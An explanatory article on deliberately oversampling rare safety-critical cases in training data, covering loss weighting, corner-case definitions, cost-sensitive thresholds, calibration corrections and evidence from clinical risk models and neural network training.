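# Deliberately biased training data: oversampling rare safety-critical cases

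## What it means to bias training data on purpose

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. A developer gathers a training set, for instance a million road images that people have labelled, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. What the model can do depends on what the training set contained and in what proportions. Developers of safety-critical systems sometimes give rare, dangerous situations a much larger share of the training on purpose than those situations have in the world. This is usually called oversampling, and it is used in driving systems, medical devices and language models.

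Suppose a car's camera is used only to flag a person lying on the road. Its developer has 1,000,000 training frames (single images taken from video), of which 100 show such a person and the other 999,900 show ordinary traffic. Those 100 frames come from only 20 encounters, where an encounter is one independent real event that may yield many similar frames.

### Why a rare case barely moves the average loss

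During training, a loss function L turns each prediction into a number that is small when the prediction is close to the correct label and larger when it is far off. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out the standard formulation. Write h for the model, x for an input, y for its label and m for the number of training examples. Training then looks for the h with the smallest empirical risk:

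R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

Empirical risk is the average loss over the training set. It stands in for the true risk, the expected loss over all the inputs the system will encounter, which nobody can compute because nobody knows how likely each input is.

Each example has a weight of 1/m in that average. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A camera model that never flags anybody is useless, but it is wrong on only 100 frames in a million, so its average loss is 0.0001 and its accuracy is 99.99%.

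Neural networks usually train on a log loss instead, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so that confident mistakes cost more. This helps less than one might hope. Suppose the model gives the correct answer one chance in a million on every frame with a person lying on the road. The loss on each of those frames is about 13.8, and all 100 of them together add 0.0014 to the average. If the loss on ordinary frames averages 0.05, an improvement of just under 3% on ordinary frames lowers the total by as much as perfect performance on every rare one. (The proportions shift later in training, when the ordinary loss has become very small and the rare frames make up more of what is left.)

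This calculation does not depend on how much harm a mistake does. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that common loss functions measure an abstract distance between predicted and true values, not loss of life or of quality of life. Under the crude loss, driving over a person adds 1 to the total, the same as braking for a shadow.

There are two further reasons to doubt averages. First, the theory behind empirical risk relies on laws of large numbers, but any actual system meets a finite number of inputs and can do much worse on them than its expected loss suggests. For a driver who comes upon a person lying on the road once in a lifetime, good performance on all the other frames is little help. Second, some inputs are so improbable that the training set has none of them. The model's behaviour on these inputs depends entirely on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into that type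 of model, because there is no evidence to correct it.

### Deliberate skew and unwanted bias

The operating distribution is how often each kind of input occurs where people use the system. The training distribution is how often the model receives each kind of input during training. If a developer records whatever cars encounter as they drive around and uses each frame once, the two distributions roughly match. Oversampling a rare kind of input makes it more common in training than in operation.

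The word "bias" usually implies a fault, but the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use it more neutrally. Their technical report TR 24027 (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes perception and representation. By this definition a classifier needs bias to work, because one that treated all inputs alike would have to give them all the same label. The report therefore separates "desired bias", which a system needs to meet its objectives, from unwanted bias, which the objectives do not include. Giving frames of a person on the road a hundred times the weight of other frames fits the description of desired bias well, because this systematic difference in treatment serves the component's purpose. The report does not give oversampling as an example, and its nearest example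 is a hiring system whose developers favour one gender at the decision stage, to compensate for a societal bias in the data that reflects that gender's historical underrepresentation in the profession.

The same report defines data bias as properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to a system that performs better or worse for different groups, where a group can be any subset of objects with shared characteristics. A million frames that show everything in the proportions found on the road would count as biased if the resulting model did worse on people lying down, and oversampling such cases could be the remedy. But ISO/IEC (2024), in the later specification TS 12791, define selection bias as a kind of data bias that can arise when the samples do not represent their real-world distribution. Oversampling can therefore treat one bias and introduce another, a trade-off that the 2021 report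 explicitly allows for.

Deliberately biasing the data can also have unwanted effects. If all 20 encounters happened under street lamps, raising their share of the data strengthens the association between street lamps and alarms.

The advantage of a deliberate skew is that the developer has a record of its size. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that developers who cannot know which distribution their samples came from cannot use the standard corrections for a mismatch. Knowing the size matters because oversampling raises the probabilities the model outputs, and therefore how often it crosses a fixed alarm threshold. It also matters for testing, because TS 12791 requires test data to be representative, though it exempts training data from that rule when the algorithm is specifically designed to exploit non-representative data.

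### Four ways to raise the share of a rare case

The plainest method is to repeat recorded examples, which is oversampling in the narrow sense. The oversampling factor, w, is how many times more often the training procedure draws a rare example than an ordinary one. With w = 100, the camera's 100 rare frames become 10,000 draws. Together with 999,900 ordinary frames that makes 1,009,900 draws in one pass, and the rare share is 10,000 / 1,009,900, or 0.99%. For a case whose original share is p, the new share is

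q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The odds of drawing a rare frame rise by a factor of exactly 100. The share of rare frames rises by slightly less, from 0.01% to 0.99%, because the total grows too. Each encounter now supplies 500 draws on average.

In reweighting, the developer draws each frame once but multiplies the loss on rare frames by 100. This gives the same weighted average loss as oversampling, because 100 copies of a frame contribute 100 times its loss to the sum. The two methods differ in the order and grouping of the examples during training. However, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, warn that importance weighting can be ineffective for deep networks that train for many passes over the data.

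Targeted collection means recording new real examples of the chosen case. It is slow, and it raises ethical problems when the case is a person lying in traffic. Synthesis means making examples with a simulator, a generative model or edits to existing images.

A fifth option is to discard ordinary frames instead of adding rare ones. For the camera, keeping one ordinary frame in a hundred gives the same 0.99% as w = 100. Random deletion can remove an entire class of sample, as Haltakov (2021) illustrates in a BMW Group presentation on balancing datasets. He also shows a more careful version that removes only images similar to others in the set.

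The methods differ in how many distinct encounters they provide, even when they produce the same share of rare frames. The table assumes that a collection campaign finds 80 new encounters with five frames each, and that a generator produces 9,900 artificial frames.

| Method | Rare share of training | Real encounters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.01% | 20 |
| Repeat each rare frame 100 times | 0.99% | 20 |
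| Multiply the loss on rare frames by 100 | 0.99% of total weight | 20 |
| Record 80 new encounters | 0.05% | 100 |
| Add 9,900 synthetic frames | 0.99% | 20, plus whatever the generator varies |
| Discard 99% of ordinary frames | 0.99% | 20 |

Only targeted collection adds new information about how people lie on roads, but it barely raises the share of such examples in the training set. Repetition and reweighting raise that share a great deal but add no information, which is why Haltakov notes that repetition is "prone to overfitting", meaning that the model may fit the particular examples instead of what they have in common. Discarding ordinary frames loses information about everything else.

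Synthesis is harder to classify. Mirroring a frame adds one small piece of knowledge from the developer, that a person lying the other way round is still a person. A simulator adds its makers' knowledge of bodies, clothes and light, along with their mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues want evidence that synthetic samples represent the real world, and they list demonstrating this as an open problem. Some evidence suggests that the content of the added samples matters more than their number. *A-Eye* (2022), a study of pedestrian detection, reports no gain on 21 critical test scenes from upsampling pedestrians alone, and a small gain from adding new corner-case scenes.

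### What counts as a corner case

A developer who plans to oversample has to decide which cases to oversample, and the literature on automated driving usually calls the candidates corner cases. The term has no settled meaning, but for everyday purposes a corner case is an unusual input or combination of conditions on which a model is likely to fail. Attempts at a precise definition tend to keep only one of these two criteria, either unusualness or likely failure. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, reports that some researchers understand corner cases mainly as rare combinations of input parameter values, but adds that rarity may not be what characterises them.

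A loss-based definition keeps the failure. For an input x, take the prediction ŷ with the lowest expected loss, multiply the loss by a relevance weight r, and call x a corner case if the result exceeds a threshold τ:

E[ r(x, y, c) × L(ŷ, y) ] > τ

The expectation is taken over the labels y that x might have, and c is the context of the task, such as the distance to an object. For example, r is large for a pedestrian directly in front of the car and small for one on the horizon. Nobody knows the true label probabilities, so a developer has to use a model's estimates, and the result depends on the model and on how good those estimates are.

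Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, keep the unusualness. For them a newly observed input x with label y is a corner case if and only if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

P_train(x, y) ≈ 0

One definition divides corner cases into semantic ones, in which an unknown object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, and covariate ones, in which the whole image shifts, as it does in fog. It does not consider harm. It was motivated partly by the objection that definitions by example reflect what people find difficult. For example, an established taxonomy classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams.

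A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is a dangerous but frequent case in a training set with thousands of such scenes. Schmidt and colleagues do not classify it as a corner case. They list it as a "risky scenario", which the data already contain, and they attribute the remaining difficulty to behaviour (a car should slow down near parked cars) rather than perception. Under the loss-based definition, whether the scene qualifies as a corner case depends on the chosen relevance and threshold. With an expected loss of 0.02 and a threshold of 1, it qualifies at a relevance of 100, where the product of relevance and expected loss is 2, but not at a relevance of 40, where the product is 0.8.

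An aeroplane in the sky above the road is rare and harmless to a car. Schmidt and colleagues use nearly this example, since the street-scene dataset Cityscapes contains no aeroplanes, and under their definition the aeroplane is a corner case for a model trained without any. Under the loss-based definition it is not. The model may well be badly wrong about the aeroplane, with a loss of 3, for example, but multiplying that by a relevance of 0.01 gives only 0.03.

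So the two definitions can disagree on both cases. Schmidt and colleagues object that relevance weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on a specific model. The pedestrian's change from 2 to 0.8 supports the first objection. But the weights need not be arbitrary. *What Does Really Count* (2023) aims to estimate them for different types of corner case, partly to guide the choice of training data. The distributional definition also depends on an unstated choice. Any single image is extremely improbable, so "≈ 0" means nothing until someone picks a density estimate and a cut-off, as Schmidt and colleagues do in their detection method.

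A more serious problem here is that Schmidt and colleagues treat a case as resolved once the training set includes data for it. The camera's training set has 100 frames of people lying on the road, so by their definition inputs like those are no longer corner cases, even though the model that never flags anybody still misses all of them. The loss-based definition is the better guide on this point because it reflects how the model performs on such inputs.

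A rare safety-critical case is an input that seldom occurs in operation but on which an error can cause serious harm. Neither of the earlier definitions picks out exactly these cases, which are the ones a developer wants to oversample. The aeroplane does not qualify because an error on it would be harmless. The pedestrian behind the parked car does not qualify because the scene is common and already carries some weight in the average. A person lying on the road qualifies regardless of how many copies the developer adds or which model they train, because the definition depends on frequency and harm in the world.

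### Balance against fidelity

Oversampling improves a dataset by one standard and worsens it by another. Ashmore and colleagues, who survey ways of gathering evidence that a learned component is safe, name four properties that a dataset should have.

- Relevant: the data bear on the behaviour that developers want in the intended setting. German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads.
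- Complete: the samples cover the possible inputs with suitable distributions and combinations of features. A set of animal photographs in which each species always has the same background is incomplete.
- Balanced: features, and above all classes, have comparable numbers of samples.
- Accurate: the measurements and labels are right. This can be less simple than it sounds, since two annotators may disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

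In their scheme, balance is an internal property because anyone can check it by counting, without knowing anything about roads. Completeness is external, since judging it requires knowledge of where the system will operate.

The list does not include fidelity to the operating distribution, which conflicts directly with balance. A faithful set for the camera needs w = 1 and has 9,999 ordinary frames for every rare one. Exact balance needs w = 9,999, which gives 999,900 draws of each kind. A person then lies on the road in half of the frames, 5,000 times the real frequency. Setting w = 100 gives about 100 ordinary draws for each rare one, which is neither faithful nor balanced. This is no argument against w = 100, because neither property is the goal.

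Ashmore and colleagues say that data from the operational use of the planned system are relevant by definition. They also say that samples highly unlikely to occur in operation can increase relevance, though they admit this sounds counter-intuitive. Their example is the adversarial input, crafted so that a person would classify it correctly but the model confidently gets it wrong. Adding such inputs with correct labels can reduce errors. Relevance in this sense depends on the behaviour a model learns from the data, and the frequencies in the data can be quite unlike those on the road.

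Completeness similarly leaves room for choice, because a dataset can cover the operational domain in many different proportions. Ashmore and colleagues describe this domain as a set of inputs that the model may receive. It includes a fly on the lens but not a cracked lens, which belongs in a separate domain of system failures. Repeating examples doesn't cover more of the set. If the 20 encounters include nobody in dark clothing on wet asphalt, raising w from 1 to 100 doesn't add that case.

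Class counts can also hide an imbalance within a class. If 90 of the 100 rare frames show daylight, so do 9,000 of the 10,000 draws. Ashmore and colleagues consider such feature imbalances easy to detect, but they list how these affect the model and how to correct them as open problems. Oversampling also makes the training data less accurate by repeating labeling errors. If an annotator mistook a discarded coat for a person in one of the rare frames, that error enters the training 100 times.

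## Oversampling as a change in the cost of errors

Drawing a frame 100 times during training instead of once gives errors on that frame 100 times the weight. For an ideal model, lowering the alarm threshold after training would have the same effect.

### From repeated frames to costlier mistakes

When the developer repeats each rare frame w times, the empirical risk becomes:

R_w(h) = (1/M) × [ w × (total loss on rare frames) + (total loss on ordinary frames) ]

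The number of draws, M, is the same for every candidate model, so it does not affect which one is best. The model with the lowest R_w is therefore also the best model for the original million frames if each error on a rare frame counts w times as much.

If each error adds 1 to the loss, a model that never flags anybody has a loss of 100 on the original data, because it misses all 100 people it should find. A model that finds all 100 but raises 5,000 false alarms has a loss of 5,000, so the useless model scores better. After oversampling, each miss counts 100 times, which raises the first model's loss to 10,000 and makes the second model better. The two would tie if the second model raised 10,000 false alarms, or 100 for each person the first model misses.

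Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the costs themselves, which can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost given the input, and sometimes that means acting on the less likely possibility. A bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alarm is the better choice when the probability p of the rare class is at least

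p* = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, p* is 1/101, or about 1%.

Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, so they use a decision threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of ordinary training examples by p*/(1 − p*) makes a threshold of 0.5 give the decisions wanted at a threshold of p*. For p* = 1/101, the multiplier is 1/100, which has the same effect as repeating each rare frame 100 times.

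Anyone who picks w and leaves the threshold at 0.5 is therefore deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, whether or not they realize it. Exact balance sets that number at 9,999, which is awkward because the figure comes from how rarely people lie on roads, not from how badly they get hurt.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Suppose 101 frames look alike to the model, each with a low dark shape at the edge of the headlight beam. In one of them the shape is a person and in the other 100 it is a rubbish bag, so the true probability of a person is 1/101. With w = 100, the person frame is drawn 100 times for every one draw of each bag frame, so half of these draws are labelled "person".

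If a share q of the draws in such a group carries that label and the model outputs the score s, the average log loss is

−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = q. An ideal model, with enough data to learn every such frequency and enough flexibility to represent it, therefore outputs 0.5 for the dark shape.

The same reasoning works for any true probability p. The share of "person" labels among the draws is wp / (wp + 1 − p), the formula for the new share of a rare case, applied here to one kind of input at a time. In terms of odds,

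s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p)

Dividing the model's odds by w recovers the true odds, which correspond to a probability of p = s / (s + w(1 − s)).

| Score of the ideal model, w = 100 | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 90.9% |

A score of 0.99 here corresponds to a true probability of only about 0.5. The distortion matters less when the image leaves little doubt. If a clear daylight frame has a true probability of 0.9999, multiplying its odds by 100 barely changes the score. In the ideal case, oversampling changes decisions only on ambiguous inputs such as the dark shape.

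### Why a moved threshold does the same work

Multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change their order, so every threshold on the oversampled model has an equivalent threshold on a model trained on the real proportions. A camera that flags frames when s exceeds 0.5 would raise the alarm on exactly the same frames as one that flags them when p exceeds 1/101.

With ample data and a model able to represent the truth, a lower threshold achieves everything that oversampling would. It is also easier to change, because the model doesn't need retraining. If the developer later decides that a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms, the new threshold is 1/51. For the methods he examined, Elkan recommends training on the data as given and then computing decisions from the model's probabilities. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal and unknown* (Maloof, 2003)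 reports a small comparison on one problem, in which resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. This curve plots the share of real cases found against the share of ordinary cases that set off a false alarm, so points on it are different settings of the same trade-off.

Elkan's example of a method that handles imbalance badly is the decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions. Pruning removes branches that seem to add little, and when one class is rare, a common algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that labels every input ordinary. That tree gives every input the same probability, so no threshold can separate them. Even then the data need not change, since the experiments Elkan reviews favour smoothed probabilities with little or no pruning.

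Too few rare events can also spoil the probabilities. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, study outcomes such as wars using logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an event as a weighted sum of the inputs. They show that it underestimates rare events even with thousands of observations. The many ordinary cases reveal the full range of ordinary inputs, while the few rare ones seldom reach the edges of theirs, so the boundary settles too far into the territory of the rare class. For one simplified model, with n observations and an average event probability π, they approximate the error in the log-odds as

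(π − 0.5) / (n × π × (1 − π))

For rare events this is roughly −1/(2 × the number of events). Twenty independent events give −0.025, an understatement of the odds by about 2.5%, which is hardly alarming. But King and Zeng expect larger effects in models with many parameters, neural networks among them, and repeating the camera's frames leaves the number of independent encounters at 20. (Real neural networks also depart from the ideal case in how they learn, which is the subject of the next section.)

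### Recovering the real base rate

A developer who has oversampled and wants usable probabilities can correct them afterwards. The base rate is the share of inputs in operation that belong to a class. If τ is the base rate of the rare class and ȳ its share in the training data, King and Zeng subtract the following from the constant term of the logistic regression:

ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

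They call this prior correction. For the camera, τ is 0.0001 and ȳ is about 0.0099, so the expression comes to ln 100, or 4.61. Subtracting ln w from the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by w. The correction also applies to a neural network with a logistic output, where it changes only the constant in the last layer.

King and Zeng wanted to save on data collection. Their example has 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. Keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs can save about 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, and prior correction then restores the probabilities. They also describe weighting each example by its class's share in the population divided by its share in the sample. Weighting works better than prior correction when the model has the wrong form, but is somewhat less efficient when the form is right.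 It suits data collected in skewed proportions but would be pointless for repeated frames, because 100 copies at a hundredth of the weight add up to the original frame.

Sometimes the developer knows the training proportions but not the base rate where the system will run, for instance in a new city. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the base rate from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts with a guess, corrects the model's outputs to match it, takes the average corrected probability as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle. In tests that included a multilayer neural network, they found that adjusted outputs were always more accurate than unadjusted ones when the class shares had changed. The method looks fragile for something as rare as a person lying on the road, because with a base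 rate of 0.0001, an average error of 0.0001 on ordinary frames would double the first estimate.

All these corrections assume that only the class shares have changed, and that the mix of cases within each class is the same in training as in operation. Repeating every rare frame equally often preserves the mix in the recordings, but other ways of raising the share may not. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients also sought care and found the right specialist, so the two groups differ in more than the illness. A camera developer would make a similar mistake by adding many recordings of people lying on a dry test track while taking the ordinary frames from public roads. The model could learn to associate the test track with a person, and subtracting a constant would not undo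 that. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy by dividing each class into subclasses and letting their shares change separately.

### Skewing a class and skewing a condition

Developers also oversample conditions, such as night or rain, but this doesn't change the proportion of rare cases within the condition. Suppose 50,000 of the camera's million frames show night, and 10 of those, or one in 5,000, show a person lying on the road. If the developer draws every night frame ten times, whatever its label, 100 of the 500,000 night draws show such a person, which is still one in 5,000.

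The factor cancels because it multiplies both classes equally. For a night-time input with true probability p and an oversampling factor v, the share of "person" labels is

vp / (vp + v(1 − p)) = p

The correct answer for each input stays the same, and only the frequency of the inputs changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, following Shimodaira (2000). King and Zeng similarly note that the best statistical model is the same whether researchers sample observations at random or at random within categories of the explanatory variables.

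Extra night frames would not change an ideal model's predictions, so there would be no effect for a change of threshold to reproduce. They can help only a model that is short of data or cannot fit everything, by giving its night-time errors more weight. They also require no correction to the model's odds. In this example, people lie on the road more often at night, so drawing the night frames ten times raises the overall share of rare frames from 0.0100% to 0.0131%. A developer who compared only those two totals could easily make the mistake of dividing odds that were already right by 1.31.

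Scores are harder to interpret when the developer oversamples only some conditions. If the developer repeats only the night frames that show a person, 100 times each, then an ideal model's score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 1% probability that a person is present at night and a 50% probability in daylight. The developer can correct this by dividing the odds by 100 at night and leaving the daylight odds unchanged, but this requires a record of which frames were repeated.

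### Evidence from clinical risk models

The best evidence on how rebalancing affects predicted probabilities comes from medicine, where doctors often act on a stated risk. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested logistic regression on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, 20% of whom had a malignancy. The models used age, lesion diameter and the number of papillary structures in the lesion. The researchers trained them on 2,695 patients and tested them on the other 674. They compared the original data with three ways of balancing the classes: repeating cases, discarding non-cases, and SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones.

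Balancing did not help the models tell patients with a malignancy from those without one. Their average AUROC, the probability that a random patient with a malignancy gets a higher score than a random patient without one, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, became much worse. The calibration intercept, the amount to add to the log-odds to make them right on average, went from about 0.06 to between −1.32 and −1.50. This is close to the shift of −1.44 that the theory predicts, because balancing 518 malignant cases against 2,177 benign ones changes their ratio by a factor of 4.2, and −ln 4.2 is −1.44.

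Lowering the threshold had much the same effect on decisions as balancing the training data. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic model trained on the original data found only 31% of the malignancies and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients. Either lowering its threshold to 0.192 (the share of malignancies in the training data) or balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5 raised detection to 69–75% and reduced correct clearance to 74–78%.

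Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each, varying the size of the training set, the number of predictors and the event rate. With 1% events, balancing gave median intercepts of −4.5 or lower; for comparison, −ln 99 is −4.6. Re-estimating the constant on the original data brought the intercepts close to zero, except for an unpenalised model with 24 predictors that had only about 25 events and 25 non-events left after undersampling. Balancing never improved the median AUROC.

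This study covered only logistic regression, so it left open whether more flexible methods behave the same way. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024; journal version February 2025) compared 30 combinations of learning algorithm and balancing method in 18 simulated scenarios. The algorithms included random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. Models trained without an imbalance correction were always calibrated at least as well as corrected models, and recalibration did not always fix the corrected ones. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a formula that converts the outputs of models trained on balanced data. In simulations and a stroke trial, the formula generally improved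 calibration and left discrimination unchanged.

Results from real datasets show where such a formula can fail. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and tested them on data with the original class proportions. Balancing the training data did not systematically improve discrimination, and it raised the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) by 0.029 to 0.080. The table below compares some of their calibration intercepts with −ln w, calculated from the class proportions in each dataset.

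| Model and task | −ln w | Original data | Cases repeated | Non-cases discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), undiagnosed diabetes | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Gradient boosting, death in intensive care within 48 hours | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

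The first three rows come close to what the theory predicts for an ideal model. In the last row, repeating cases moved the intercept by less than a third of the predicted amount. Subtracting the predicted 3.03 from that model's log-odds would overcorrect by about 2.1, making its estimated odds of death roughly eight times too low. Overcorrection in a safety system is arguably worse than the original distortion, because it understates the danger. The formula for ideal models is a sensible starting point, but the developer has to check the result against data in which cases appear at their real frequency.

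Some of the ten datasets are less informative than others, because two of the models had intercepts near −3 even on the original data, so something other than balancing had already miscalibrated them. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class shares, and note that a milder ratio such as 1:4 might do less damage. The journal version of July 2026 concludes that balancing mainly changed the class proportions implicit in the models, and that moving the threshold can typically reproduce its gains.

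Some studies have found rebalancing useful. The literature review in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026), a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which oversampling that preserved the diversity of the cases improved the detection of rare deaths. It also cites a scoping review that found mixed effects, depending on context. These results concern whether a model can find the rare cases, so they do little to rebut the findings on calibration. The same literature review mentions a study in which resampling increased apparent discrimination for some algorithms but often led them to predict too many events.

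It is less certain how much of this applies to camera models. The clinical models mostly predict outcomes that their inputs don't settle, such as whether a patient will die, while most road images are clear about what they show. Most of the clinical models also use tables of measurements rather than raw images. The shift in the odds should appear in both settings, but in a camera model it would matter mainly for ambiguous frames.

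### When the probability matters and when only the decision does

Calibration hardly matters if the camera has one fixed response to an alarm and no other component uses its score. The developer can choose a threshold by counting misses and false alarms on held-out data. A score of 0.5 for a case with a 1% probability does no harm if no one reads the score as a probability. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on the base rate.

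The probability matters when the best threshold varies. A needless stop does very little harm in an empty car park but can cause a crash on a busy motorway. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues make the same argument for medicine, where the right threshold depends on the health system and on what patients value. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, but only if the predicted risk is accurate. In their tumour study, models trained on balanced data did worse at thresholds of 30% or more than referring nobody for treatment, because they referred too many healthy women.

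It also matters when a system combines evidence. Suppose the camera outputs 0.5 for the dark shape, so the true odds of a person are 1 to 100, and an independent radar return is ten times as likely from a person as from a rubbish bag. The combined odds should be 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A system that treated the camera's score as the true probability would get odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%, and might brake hard for a bag.

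People who read a predicted probability face the same problem. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave each person who died 124 times the weight of each person who did not. If the model behaved ideally, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a real risk of 0.8%. The review lists this weighting as a methodological problem and notes that its effect is visible in the model's calibration curves.

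Overstating one person's risk may harm someone else, even though it can look like the cautious error. Carriero and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses predicted risk to decide who gets an intensive care bed. If one model scores all the patients and inflates their odds equally, it still ranks them correctly. But if two hospital departments use different models and only one model was trained on balanced data, that department's patients will seem sicker than they are and may get beds that other patients need more.

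## When oversampling changes what a neural network learns

For an ideal model with ample data, lowering the alarm threshold can do anything that oversampling does. Real networks can fall short of that ideal. Some are too small to fit every frame, many stop training before they have fitted everything, and some learn cues that work on common frames but fail on rare ones. In these cases, oversampling the rare frames can change which features the network learns. However, there is a strong argument that once a large network fits every training frame, oversampling may change almost nothing.

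### Rare frames in a training batch

Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and uses it to adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. The learning rate controls the size of the step. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

If the camera's developer uses batches of 256 frames, a batch has an average of 0.026 rare frames (256 × 0.0001), and only about one batch in 40 has any. With w = 100, the average rises to 2.5, and 92% of batches have at least one.

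For the log loss, the gradient with respect to a frame's log-odds is s − y, where s is the model's score and y is 1 if the frame shows a person lying on the road and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the network may have learned only that such frames are rare, and so output 0.0001 for every frame. Each rare frame then pushes the score up with a strength of almost 1, and each ordinary frame pushes it down with a strength of 0.0001. These pushes cancel out over the whole training set, so the overall level of the scores is already right. The network still has to learn which frames deserve a higher score, but 39 out of 40 batches contain no rare frames. After oversampling, nearly every batch contains both kinds of frame, so the network can learn from the differences between them at nearly every step.

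### Drawing a frame more often or multiplying its loss

Reweighting gives the same average gradient as oversampling, but the gradient varies much more from batch to batch. Each batch still contains only 0.026 rare frames on average. When one appears, its loss is multiplied by 100, so that frame carries 100/355, or 28%, of the batch's total weight.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, calculated the cost of this unevenness. Let f be the rare group's share of the data, a the share that the developer wants it to have, and g the size of the gradient on its examples. For a single draw, the rare group's contribution to the average squared gradient is

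a × g² with resampling, and (a² / f) × g² with reweighting

The second is a/f times as large. For the camera, a is 0.0099 and f is 0.0001, so reweighting makes this part of the noise 99 times as large.

Noise of this kind can push training away from a good solution. An and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that has two possible solutions, one suited to each group. Their stability conditions put the largest learning rate at which training stays near a group's solution at 2 with resampling and 2f/a with reweighting, where f is the group's share of the data and a is its desired share. In their simulation, the better solution belonged to a group with a desired share of 0.6 but only 0.1 of the data, so its limit with reweighting was 0.33. At a learning rate of 0.5, reweighted training left the better solution after a few steps, while resampled training stayed close to it. With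 the camera's figures, the limit for the rare group's solution would be 2 with resampling and 0.02 with reweighting.

They also compared the methods on real data. One task was to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit; 4,640 did and 36,548 did not. After five epochs, a small network's average AUROC over ten runs was 0.928 when trained on the original data, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.952 with oversampling. On a house price task, the mean squared error was 12–15% lower with oversampling than with reweighting. The networks were small and the training runs short or modest, and a developer who reweights can partly compensate with a lower learning rate. Still, a developer with a ratio as extreme as the camera's has good reason to draw rare frames more often instead of multiplying their loss.

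### Small models and short training

When a model cannot fit all its training data, the weights given to the training examples influence where it makes errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The line can't follow the whole curve, so giving some points more weight produces a different line.

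The camera's developer might face a similar choice with a small network that has room for only one of two sets of features. Suppose the first set gives 200 false alarms and misses 60 of the 100 people, while the second gives 2,000 false alarms and misses 10. Without oversampling, the first has 260 errors and the second 2,010, so training favours the first. With w = 100, the totals are 6,200 and 3,000, so training favours the second. If the developer instead kept the first set and lowered the threshold until only 10 people were missed, false alarms might rise to 8,000, because those features are poor at distinguishing people from rubbish bags. In this example, oversampling improves the trade-off between missed people and false alarms.

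A network that is large enough to fit everything may still learn common cases first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 images for each of two digits and 10 for each of the other two. Under the standard loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It could tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all four digits together, with balanced progress by step 70. (These figures describe its performance on the training images.)

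Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it appears in the labels. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, distinctions between common classes appear roughly √R times as strongly, so the model learns them about √R times sooner (3.2 times for R = 10). Suitable weighting makes the learning times equal. The simplified model reaches the same final solution with or without weighting, so weighting helps only if training stops before the model reaches that solution.

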